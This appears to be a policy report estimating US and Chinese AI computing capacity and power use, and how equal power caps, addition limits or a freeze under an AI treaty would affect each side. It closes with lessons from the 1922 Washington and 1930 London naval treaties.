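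According to a Chinese government speech cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the capacity of about 1.6 million H100s.

All these figures are for capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of that.

### Why China is short of chips

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China's legal market and restrict the machines China needs to make its own. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at a 5-nanometer-class process or worse until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the process Taiwan's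 TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei has instead shrunk the two main pieces in its latest chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, probably so that more of them would work.

Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. It also expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of them would use slower memory, and only 240,000 would have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

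Epoch converts those 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The gap in power demand is much narrower. If each Huawei chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, as those at Horinger do, the year's output needs 2.3 gigawatts. At Colossus 2's rate of about 2.15 kilowatts per chip, Nvidia's output needs 12.7 gigawatts. Huawei's figure is then about 18 percent of Nvidia's, though the true percentage is probably lower because Rubin chips draw more than that rate.

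If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But its chips' advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period.

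The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At Horinger's efficiency, these would need 25 to 38 gigawatts, several times the power China uses for AI today. Chips made in 2030 should need less power, but China could still use a large amount of power for AI well before it catches up in computation.

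### The case for faster Chinese progress

The 1 percent forecast leaves out smuggled memory, slower kinds of memory and all of China's other chipmakers. Huawei's production has also grown fast, from 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025 by SemiAnalysis's estimates, and Epoch's forecast for 2026 is nearly triple the 2024 figure. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented an accelerated chip roadmap in September 2026.

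Huawei's next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 384 in the CloudMatrix and 72 in an Nvidia rack. But Epoch notes that distant chips in such a system must share connections, so performance depends heavily on the software and the task.

Chinese companies have shown that they can train large models on these chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds this technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The model is competent but below the frontier. Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days.

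Cunningham's most important estimate for a power cap is that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token (a short piece of text) as a GB300. If so, China's disadvantage per megawatt would nearly disappear when serving users. But Cunningham also estimates that a GB300 generates tokens about three times as fast, so it would have to draw about three times the power for the energy per token to be equal. Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 and the planned Horinger building imply that a GB300 draws only about 1.2 times as much power, which would make it about 2.5 times as efficient. Independent measurements of a working 950DT system would help settle which estimate is right.

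Training is much less favorable to China. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascend chips.

The long-term trend in chip performance also looks worse for China than it did. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch now expects the gap to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, partly because the newer comparison uses a more compact number format in which Nvidia's chips are especially fast.

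The evidence for faster progress is strongest for what Chinese companies can do with each chip and weaker for how many chips they will have. The number of chips matters more for China's total power use.

### Sales of Nvidia's H200

Imports could ease the shortage much sooner than Chinese factories could. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing, case by case, applications to sell the H200 to China, but kept a presumption of denial for stronger chips such as the B200, according to the Compute Law Blog. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but has more memory.

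Chinese buyers can't easily meet both governments' conditions. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States requires Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Nvidia said in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, and it assumes no data-center revenue from China in its outlook.

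Sales look less likely now than they did in January. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, describe a new American export rule and further bills in Congress. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group considers a deal with China and stricter enforcement as possible outcomes but thinks a middle path is more likely.

The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if export policy changed and China received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would need about 3.7 gigawatts at Colossus 1's compute per megawatt, which would raise China's AI data-center power by more than half.

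### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the country's total computing capacity.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for most of these. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells and gave 700,000.

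Both results depend on guesses about how many diverted chips have gone undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of them, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studied six months of trade records, says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

Nanos and colleagues give a newer and higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips provide as much compute per megawatt as the two Colossus sites, they amount to between 1.2 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, around the top of Epoch's range. Some of the difference from Epoch's estimate may be chips that arrived in 2026.

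Smuggled chips can still appear in a national count. China's customs office recorded Malaysian servers that Malaysia's customs office did not. A power cap would also cover smuggled chips if inspectors found the building that housed them.

### Rented chips and sites abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally allow. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than China's legal purchases and smuggled chips combined, and it raises the total from 1.8 million inside China to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk reached nearly the same total in a second, independent analysis based on the computing power Chinese AI models need for training and use. Grunewald (2026) similarly estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*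 that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

At 800 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the rented chips need roughly 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts, none of it from China's grid. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay would be a problem for a run split between China and Malaysia, but much less of one for a run inside a single Malaysian data center.

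American companies also own data centers abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but the estimate doesn't show how much of that capacity is outside the United States. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves both Oracle and ByteDance. A treaty that counted power by location would assign the cluster's power to Malaysia. Counting by owner could assign Oracle's part to the United States, and counting by user would assign ByteDance's use to China.

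## Equal caps calculated at several levels

The available estimates of chips, sites and electricity allow a rough calculation of what equal national caps of 5, 15, 30 and 60 gigawatts would do. The results are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts. They count IT power inside each country's borders, so the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia don't add to China's total.

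### Inputs

| Input | United States | China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power, end of 2026 | 21 GW | 6 GW | Sourced: derived from Epoch AI's data |
| H100-equivalents per MW, 2026 | 1,000 | 500 | Assumed, in line with individual sites |
| AI power, 2030 | 70 GW | 24 GW | US sourced: midpoint of the range for deliverable power. China assumed, from chip output |
| H100-equivalents per MW, 2030 | 3,800 | 750 | US sourced: extends Epoch AI's 40 percent yearly trend. China assumed |

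For 2026, these inputs give the United States 21 million H100-equivalents and China 3 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported just over 15 million worldwide in January. The US share was about 11 million, so it would have to roughly double during the year. That is plausible because the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

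China's own count supports the Chinese figure. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing capacity in June 2025 (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). *China Expects to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the total was 2,185 a year later, up 177 percent, and passed 2,450 in July 2026. A 177 percent increase on 788 is 2,183, so the newer count almost certainly uses the same unit. The July total equals about 2.5 million H100s.

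Electricity supply determines the projected US AI capacity for 2030. The grid and on-site plants could deliver 45 to 96 gigawatts of IT power, with a midpoint of about 70. Chip supply would allow slightly more than the midpoint even if annual sales stopped growing. If the world's AI capacity rises from 30 to 54 gigawatts of facility power this year and by another 24 gigawatts in each of the next four years, it will reach 150 gigawatts. A 65 percent share would give the United States about 75 gigawatts of IT power.

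American companies can probably afford the construction too. Adding 49 gigawatts of IT power requires about 64 gigawatts of facility power, which would cost $1.9 trillion at Epoch's $30 billion per gigawatt, or $480 billion a year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and would invest about 75 percent more in 2026. It also warns that this spending now exceeds what the companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so it depends on investor sentiment.

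Other forecasts fall on both sides of 70 gigawatts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says American AI data centers could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand from AI Model* gives an older forecast of more than 50. If both figures are for facility power, they equal about 77 and 38 gigawatts of IT power. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Using those numbers for on-site power would make the American range about 48 to 70 gigawatts, so 70 may be somewhat high.

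The supply of chips, not power, limits AI in China. *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* (ruima) cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that China's AI will need power through 2030 equal to only 1 to 5 percent of what the country added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers at home.

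The 24-gigawatt figure assumes that China adds 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and doubles its additions every year, to 8 million in 2030, which would bring its total to 18 million. The additions lie between Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei (about 1 million in 2028) and its optimistic one (12 to 18 million in 2030), which allows for smuggled parts and other Chinese chipmakers.

Compute per megawatt in China is the least certain input. Huawei plans to quadruple chip performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. But Epoch expects the manufacturing process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from putting more silicon in each chip, which also uses more power. An increase from 500 to 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt allows for some improvement in efficiency, but much less than the fourfold gain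 per chip.

American chips could improve faster than the trend. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. At the trend rate of 40 percent a year, that gain would take five years.

### Results for equal caps

In this table, computation is in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year and cap | Binds US? | US gives up | US computation left | Binds China? | China gives up | China's computation left |
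|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, 5 GW | Yes | 16 GW | 5 | Yes | 1 GW | 2.5 |
| 2026, 15 GW | Yes | 6 GW | 15 | No | 0 | 3 |
| 2026, 30 GW | No | 0 | 21 | No | 0 | 3 |
| 2026, 60 GW | No | 0 | 21 | No | 0 | 3 |
| 2030, 5 GW | Yes | 65 GW | 19 | Yes | 19 GW | 4 |
| 2030, 15 GW | Yes | 55 GW | 57 | Yes | 9 GW | 11 |
| 2030, 30 GW | Yes | 40 GW | 114 | No | 0 | 18 |
| 2030, 60 GW | Yes | 10 GW | 228 | No | 0 | 18 |

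An equal cap binds both China and the United States if it is below the AI power that either country would have without a cap. If the cap falls between their two uncapped levels, it binds only the United States, which would have more AI power in both 2026 and 2030. That range is 6 to 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 24 to 70 gigawatts in 2030. A cap above both levels changes nothing.

A 30-gigawatt cap signed today would limit neither country at first. On these growth paths, it would begin to limit the United States during 2027 and still wouldn't limit China in 2030. A 15-gigawatt cap would immediately force American companies to switch off working data centers, but would start to limit China only near the end of the decade.

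When an equal cap binds both countries, the country with the higher uncapped path gives up more, both in gigawatts and as a percentage of its path. If the paths are H and L and the cap is K, the countries give up H − K and L − K. The difference is H − L at any such cap, which is 15 gigawatts in 2026 and 46 in 2030. An equal cap can therefore take more gigawatts from China than from the United States only if China's uncapped path overtakes America's.

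Without a treaty, the United States would have about 15 times as much computation as China in 2030. A 30-gigawatt cap would reduce this lead to about 6 times, and any cap low enough to constrain both countries would reduce it to 5 times, the ratio of their computation per megawatt. China would have less computation under a 15-gigawatt cap than without one, but the American lead would be much smaller.

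These computation figures are probably a little low for a country at the cap, because its companies would switch off their least efficient chips first. The power estimates are more uncertain, with 2026 ranges of 12 to 36 gigawatts for the United States and 2 to 11 for China. A 15-gigawatt cap therefore might not bind the United States yet, and it almost certainly wouldn't bind China.

### Limits on additions, and a freeze

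Wenger's proposal on Continuations would limit the data centers that each country adds, so existing capacity would not count toward the limit as it would under a total cap. The next table compares such limits with equal total caps in 2030. It assumes that a country can save unused additions for later years.

| Rule from the end of 2026 | US power, 2030 | US gives up | China's power, 2030 | China gives up | US lead in computation |
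|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 70 GW | 0 | 24 GW | 0 | 15 to 1 |
| Total of 15 GW each | 15 GW | 55 GW | 15 GW | 9 GW | 5 to 1 |
| Total of 30 GW each | 30 GW | 40 GW | 24 GW | 0 | 6 to 1 |
| Add up to 2 GW a year each | 29 GW | 41 GW | 14 GW | 10 GW | 10 to 1 |
| Add up to 5 GW a year each | 41 GW | 29 GW | 24 GW | 0 | 9 to 1 |
| Freeze | 21 GW | 49 GW | 6 GW | 18 GW | 18 to 1 |

A freeze is the worst rule for China. China would give up 75 percent of its projected 2030 power capacity, compared with 70 percent for the United States, and the American lead in computation would be larger than without a treaty. American companies could keep replacing old chips with much better ones, while China would be limited to 6 gigawatts of less efficient hardware.

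The carry-over rule matters for China because most of its growth comes late. On the assumed path, China adds about 1 gigawatt in 2027 and nearly 10 in 2030. Under a strict limit of 5 gigawatts in any one year, with no carry-over, it would reach only 19 gigawatts instead of 24. The United States, which adds about 12 a year, would reach 41 either way.

Wenger would also let other countries that join the treaty build more gigawatt-scale data centers to serve their own people. American and Chinese companies could rent space there. Unless the treaty counted such leases toward the caps, the limit would shift some construction abroad, and American companies could afford more of it than Chinese companies could.

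### How many more megawatts China would need

For equal computation, the ratio of Chinese to American power has to be the inverse of the ratio of compute per megawatt:

P(China) / P(US) = e(US) / e(China)

The extra power that China needs depends heavily on which chips are compared.

| Comparison | Extra MW in China for every 1,000 MW in the US |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 and Huawei CloudMatrix 384, training | 920 |
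| National averages assumed for 2026 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 and Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,290 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 1,470 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger's next building | 3,290 |
| National averages assumed for 2030 | 4,070 |

The third row uses Cottier and Bye's figures of 0.76 H100-equivalents for an Ascend 910C and about 2.5 for a B200 or B300. It also uses the power per chip, which is about 1.5 kilowatts at Horinger and 2.15 at Colossus 2.

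To match all American AI computation today, China would need about 42 gigawatts, 36 more than it has. In 2030 it would need about 355 gigawatts, 331 more than on its assumed path. That is more than the average output of all the power plants China plans to add by then, about 320 gigawatts. Yew and Wen report that Elon Musk expects China's growing electricity supply to help it overtake all other countries in computing power one day. China can't do this by 2030 unless its chips improve far faster than assumed here.

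The ratio is smaller for work that depends on memory speed. Epoch expects Huawei's 2028 output to be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2 percent in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data. If the same difference applied to each megawatt, China would need less than twice America's power in 2030 for such work, instead of five times. But Epoch thinks Huawei's immature software makes its chips slower in practice than their specifications.

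A treaty could give China a larger cap to make up for its less efficient chips. With the 2026 averages, 15 gigawatts for the United States would support as much computing as 30 for China. China couldn't use that allowance for years, and if it later got better chips, it would have a large advantage under the same treaty.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table tests a 30-gigawatt cap in 2030 against other paths.

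| Scenario | US path | China's path | US gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 70 GW | 24 GW | 40 GW | 0 |
| China buys 3 million H200s a year | 70 GW | 39 GW | 40 GW | 9 GW |
| Chinese chip output grows 2.5-fold a year | 70 GW | 38 GW | 40 GW | 8 GW |
| Same growth, but no gain in efficiency | 70 GW | 59 GW | 40 GW | 29 GW |
| American buildout slips by two years | 46 GW | 24 GW | 16 GW | 0 |
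| Last two scenarios together | 46 GW | 59 GW | 16 GW | 29 GW |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers an H200 sale for 2026, and the H200 scenario repeats that sale every year from 2027 to 2030. In this scenario, a 30-gigawatt cap would bind both countries, but it would still constrain the United States much more than China.

If Washington lifted export controls completely, China could buy Nvidia's newest chips, and money would probably become its main limit. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion Chinese plan for a national network of data centers that would run mostly on domestic chips. At Horinger's cost of $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, $295 billion would pay for about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and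 Anthropic combined. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least through 2027, so supply would also be tight at first.

Export controls would matter more under a binding cap than without one. With both countries capped at 15 gigawatts in 2030, China would have 11 million H100-equivalents if it used its own chips, or 57 million if it used American ones. Switching to American chips could therefore bring it to parity with the United States without using more power. This would give the United States a strong reason to keep the controls in place alongside the treaty, and would give China a strong reason to demand their removal.

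In the fast-growth scenario, the amount of computing power China adds grows 2.5-fold each year, matching the growth in worldwide sales since 2024. China's output in 2030 would be about 15.6 million H100-equivalents, within Epoch's optimistic range. If the new chips were no more efficient than Horinger's, China's projected power demand would rise to 59 gigawatts, and a power cap would therefore constrain China more.

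American delays alone are unlikely to reverse the result. The American path would fall below China's 24 gigawatts only if the United States added less than 3 gigawatts in four years, compared with 49 in the central case. Morgan Stanley forecast a 44-gigawatt shortfall, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. Subtracting all of it would still leave the American path at 26 gigawatts. This is a harsh test because the central path already allows for a power shortage.

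The result reverses only in the last scenario, when China produces many inefficient chips and the United States falls two years behind. China would then give up nearly twice as many gigawatts as the United States. But with both countries at 30 gigawatts, the United States would still have about eight times as much computation as China.

### Counting all data centers

Most official statistics cover all data centers, including those for ordinary websites, banking and video. By that measure the two countries are almost equal. American data centers drew an average of 22 gigawatts in 2024, and Chinese ones drew 19 in 2025. The gap is wider when both figures are for the same year. For 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* gives 184 to 231 terawatt-hours for the United States and 140 for China, or averages of 21 to 26 gigawatts and 16 gigawatts.

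The projections for 2030 put China ahead. According to Li, Chinese officials project about 800 terawatt-hours, an average of 91 gigawatts, while Berkeley Lab's reference case for the United States is 649, or 74 gigawatts. If these projections are right, counting all data centers reverses the effect of a 50-gigawatt cap:

| 50-gigawatt cap in 2030 | US gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Average draw of all data centers | 24 GW | 41 GW |
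| IT power of AI data centers | 20 GW | 0 |

A negotiator could honestly say that the cap binds China harder, or that it binds only the United States, depending on this definition.

How a treaty defines power matters even if it covers only AI. The Decoder puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts around the start of 2026, while Epoch AI puts them at about 30. The two figures cover nearly the same hardware, but the lower one counts only the chips' rated power, while the higher one multiplies that by 2.5 to include servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the rougher rule that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

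America's 21 gigawatts of IT power corresponds to about 27 gigawatts of facility power but only 11 to 14 gigawatts of rated chip power. The United States already exceeds a 15-gigawatt cap on IT or facility power, but not one on rated chip power.

Chinese statistics have a similar problem. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports that "internet data services" used 49.4 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026. Their use had grown 44 percent in a year, yet it averaged 11 gigawatts, well below the 19 gigawatts that computing centers drew in 2025. The two categories must cover different facilities.

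### China's official projection and its chip supply

China's official electricity projection is hard to reconcile with estimates of its chips. The assumed 24 gigawatts of IT power would draw an average of about 22 gigawatts, including cooling, if the data centers ran at 70 percent of capacity. Chinese data centers for other purposes draw perhaps 16 gigawatts today. Even if that doubled by 2030, the total would be 54 gigawatts, far below the projected 91.

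To reach 91, China would need about 65 gigawatts of AI IT power, enough for 49 million H100-equivalents at 750 per megawatt. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the industry ministry's goal for computing capacity, which equals only about 10 million H100s. China's official electricity figures therefore imply about five times as much computing as its official computing goal.

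The computing target is probably too low. In July, China had a quarter of the 2030 goal, and if the increase from June to July continued, it would reach the goal in late 2028. Earlier forecasts were also too low. The research firm IDC, cited by Tao, projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, but the official count was about 1,590. Low efficiency could explain more of the gap. If all the chips were as inefficient as those planned for Horinger's next building, the official target would need 36 gigawatts instead of 13.

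The electricity projection is probably also too high, because Chinese grid companies risk shortages if they forecast too little demand but only some idle lines if they forecast too much. But it can't be dismissed as bureaucratic exaggeration. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie independently projects 774 terawatt-hours for Chinese data centers in 2030, according to China Daily. Going from 170 to 800 terawatt-hours in five years requires growth of 36 percent a year, which is slower than the recent growth of internet data services.

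The IEA, however, projects only 950 terawatt-hours for the whole world in 2030. The American and Chinese projections add up to 1,449 terawatt-hours, so at least one of the three is badly wrong. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces* (2026) forecasts that the United States will keep a substantial lead in installed data-center capacity through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with China using more electricity.

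The chip estimates are better evidence for setting a cap on AI power, because they start with the memory and silicon needed to make the chips. If the official electricity projection is right instead, China would reach 65 gigawatts of AI power in 2030, close to America's 70. A 60-gigawatt cap would reduce China's total by 5 gigawatts and America's by 10.

### Breakout

If the treaty collapsed, countries would first restart the sites they had switched off to comply. A 15-gigawatt cap at the end of 2026 would idle 6 gigawatts of American data centers and none in China. If the chips and grid connections stayed in place, American companies could quickly regain 6 million H100-equivalents, twice China's entire stock. A treaty could prevent this by requiring companies to remove the chips or give up the connections. If they gave up the connections, utilities would offer the electricity to other customers,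 and the data centers might have to wait for it again.

A larger expansion would need new chips. Ten gigawatts would run about 4.7 million Nvidia chips at Colossus 2's power per chip, which is nearly ten months of Nvidia's expected 2026 output. The same power would run 6.7 million Huawei chips at Horinger's power per chip, which is more than four years of Huawei's 2026 output. By 2030, on the central path, China could make enough chips for 10 gigawatts in about a year, but they would provide only about a fifth as much computation as 10 gigawatts of American hardware.

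These times assume that the chip factories keep running during the treaty. That may be unrealistic for Nvidia, because companies that can't add power have less reason to buy chips beyond replacements. Huawei's customers could keep adding power under a 15-gigawatt cap until late in the decade, so its production lines would run closer to full capacity than Nvidia's.

The United States would also need electricity for new sites. Yew and Wen cite an IEA estimate that transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. On-site gas plants are faster to build, but the IEA calculates that they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center requires, so a 10-gigawatt expansion would need 13 to 17 gigawatts of generators. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Ten gigawatts would require about 70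 projects of that size, all competing for the same turbines and electricians.

Flexible demand could help in an emergency. Ostrovsky reports that partly shutting down data centers at peak times could free 76 gigawatts of capacity on the American grid and would reduce the data centers' yearly electricity use by only 0.25 percent. This would be technically difficult, but a government that saw a rival breaking out of a treaty could order cuts that companies now resist.

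China would have the electricity sooner, but it would still need buildings. Epoch AI finds that earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to operation at nearly full capacity, and estimates 550 days for a similar building in Wuhu. Installing servers in a finished building takes roughly three months. China could avoid most of this delay by completing empty data centers during the treaty, since a building without chips draws almost no power.

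Stockpiled chips are the biggest danger of a treaty that limits only power. Under a 15-gigawatt cap in 2030, China could legally store chips that would draw 9 gigawatts in warehouses next to empty halls with working substations, and have them running within months. The United States could do the same with more powerful chips if it kept finished sites connected to the grid but idle. Wenger's accounts of processors and memory would reveal such a stockpile, but he doesn't say whether his plan would allow one.

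## How earlier arms treaties chose units between unequal sides

Negotiators faced a similar problem with warships in the 1920s and nuclear missiles in the 1970s. One country could build faster than another, and their weapons differed so much that any way of counting them favored one side.

### Battleship tonnage in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The United States could win if Congress kept paying. But at the opening of the Washington Naval Conference in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that all three immediately stop building them for at least ten years, according to the speech in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported that the United States offered to scrap 15 new ships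 totaling 618,000 tons and 15 old ones totaling 227,740 tons. Some of the new ships were already 60 to 80 percent complete.

Hughes measured navies by the tonnage of their capital ships. Fanning (1994) explains in *Peace and Disarmament* that delegates considered this the simplest measure because a ship's guns, armor, speed and age usually went along with its weight. Watts are attractive as a unit for capping AI for the same reason.

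Hughes based the ratio between the fleets on existing strength, giving credit for work already done on unfinished ships. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he put the ratio between the American and Japanese fleets nearer to 10:5 than to the 10:6 he was offering. The alternatives, he wrote, were "competition in production or stopping where we are". The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

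| Total tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted a ship's weight without fuel, so the fuel a ship needed to cross the Pacific did not count toward a navy's tonnage limit. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have a similar choice between limiting IT power, which runs the computing equipment, and facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead.

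Japan had asked for slightly more than 60 percent of the American total, but it had good reasons to settle for 60. Fanning reports that Japan spent 32 percent of its budget on its navy in fiscal 1922, compared with 12 percent for the United States and 9 percent for Britain. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's economy at 18 percent the size of America's. If Congress had paid for an all-out race, Japan would probably have ended up with much less than 60 percent of the American fleet.

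The total tonnage allowed mattered as well as the ratio. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* describes an American naval plan that would have let the United States and Britain expand their fleets to a million tons each and Japan to 600,000. The ratio was the same as in the treaty, but the American lead over Japan would have been 400,000 tons instead of 210,000. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, recognized that limits would make the American fleet less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

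Apart from the tonnage limits, Japan also won an agreement from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the region despite its smaller fleet. Hughes accepted the trade because he thought Congress would never pay for those bases in peacetime.

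Hughes gave up shipbuilding capacity that Congress might not have fully funded. In return, the United States got a secure lead over Japan and nominal equality with Britain. Many American naval officers thought this was a bad deal. Captain Dudley Knox argued that the United States could no longer defend the Philippines and that Japan had made no matching sacrifice.

### Cruisers at Geneva and London

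The treaty set no overall limit on warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Navies soon designed cruisers up to both limits. Before the next conference, Time magazine counted 14 of these cruisers for Britain, 4 for Japan and 2 for the United States, both under construction.

President Calvin Coolidge called the conference to extend the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships, and it met at Geneva in June 1927. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted large cruisers with long range and 8-inch guns. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect 80,000 miles of sea routes. Admiral Jellicoe explained that 25 would accompany the battle fleet, leaving 45 for trade protection. About 12 of those would be refitting or refueling at any time, so Britain would have one cruiser on patrol for about every 2,500 miles.

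The United States proposed an equal limit on each country's total cruiser tonnage, and eventually refused to go above 400,000 tons. That was enough for 40 of the large cruisers it wanted. Britain's 70 cruisers would have had to average about 5,700 tons, but Britain wanted to allow 7,500 tons even for small ones. Britain proposed applying the 5:5:3 ratio only to large cruisers and restricting future cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. This would have limited the type the Americans wanted and let Britain build as many small ones as it liked.

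The smaller gun would also have made Britain's merchant fleet more useful in a war. Merchant ships could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones, and the Washington treaty let owners strengthen the decks for the smaller guns in peacetime. The New York Times correspondent at Geneva called Britain's preference for the smaller gun a trick to protect armed merchant ships.

British leaders disagreed about how seriously to take America's ability to outbuild them. Robert Cecil, one of the chief delegates, wrote home that Britain had to do what the Americans wished, since "they alone are able and willing to build to any extent". Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the budget, expected the United States to build slowly if Britain did. The cabinet sided with Churchill, and the conference failed on August 4. The Spectator (1927) blamed the Americans for refusing to give up total tonnage as the unit,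 but the British had been just as stubborn about their 70 cruisers.

Fanning quotes the American secretary of state's view that the United States had nothing to offer at Geneva. In 1921 it could give up battleships already under construction, but in 1927 it could only threaten to build cruisers that Congress had shown little interest in funding. Congress authorized 15 large cruisers in February 1929, and by that autumn Britain had reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. The vote may have helped, but both countries also had new leaders who were more eager for an agreement.

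American diplomats suggested a "yardstick" that would convert ships of different sizes and armaments into a common unit, much as H100-equivalents do for chips. The American navy's General Board objected that one class of ship could not be compared with another, and the negotiators never used the yardstick. The London treaty of 1930 instead limited classes of ships separately. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American level in large cruisers and about 70 percent in all the smaller classes together, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

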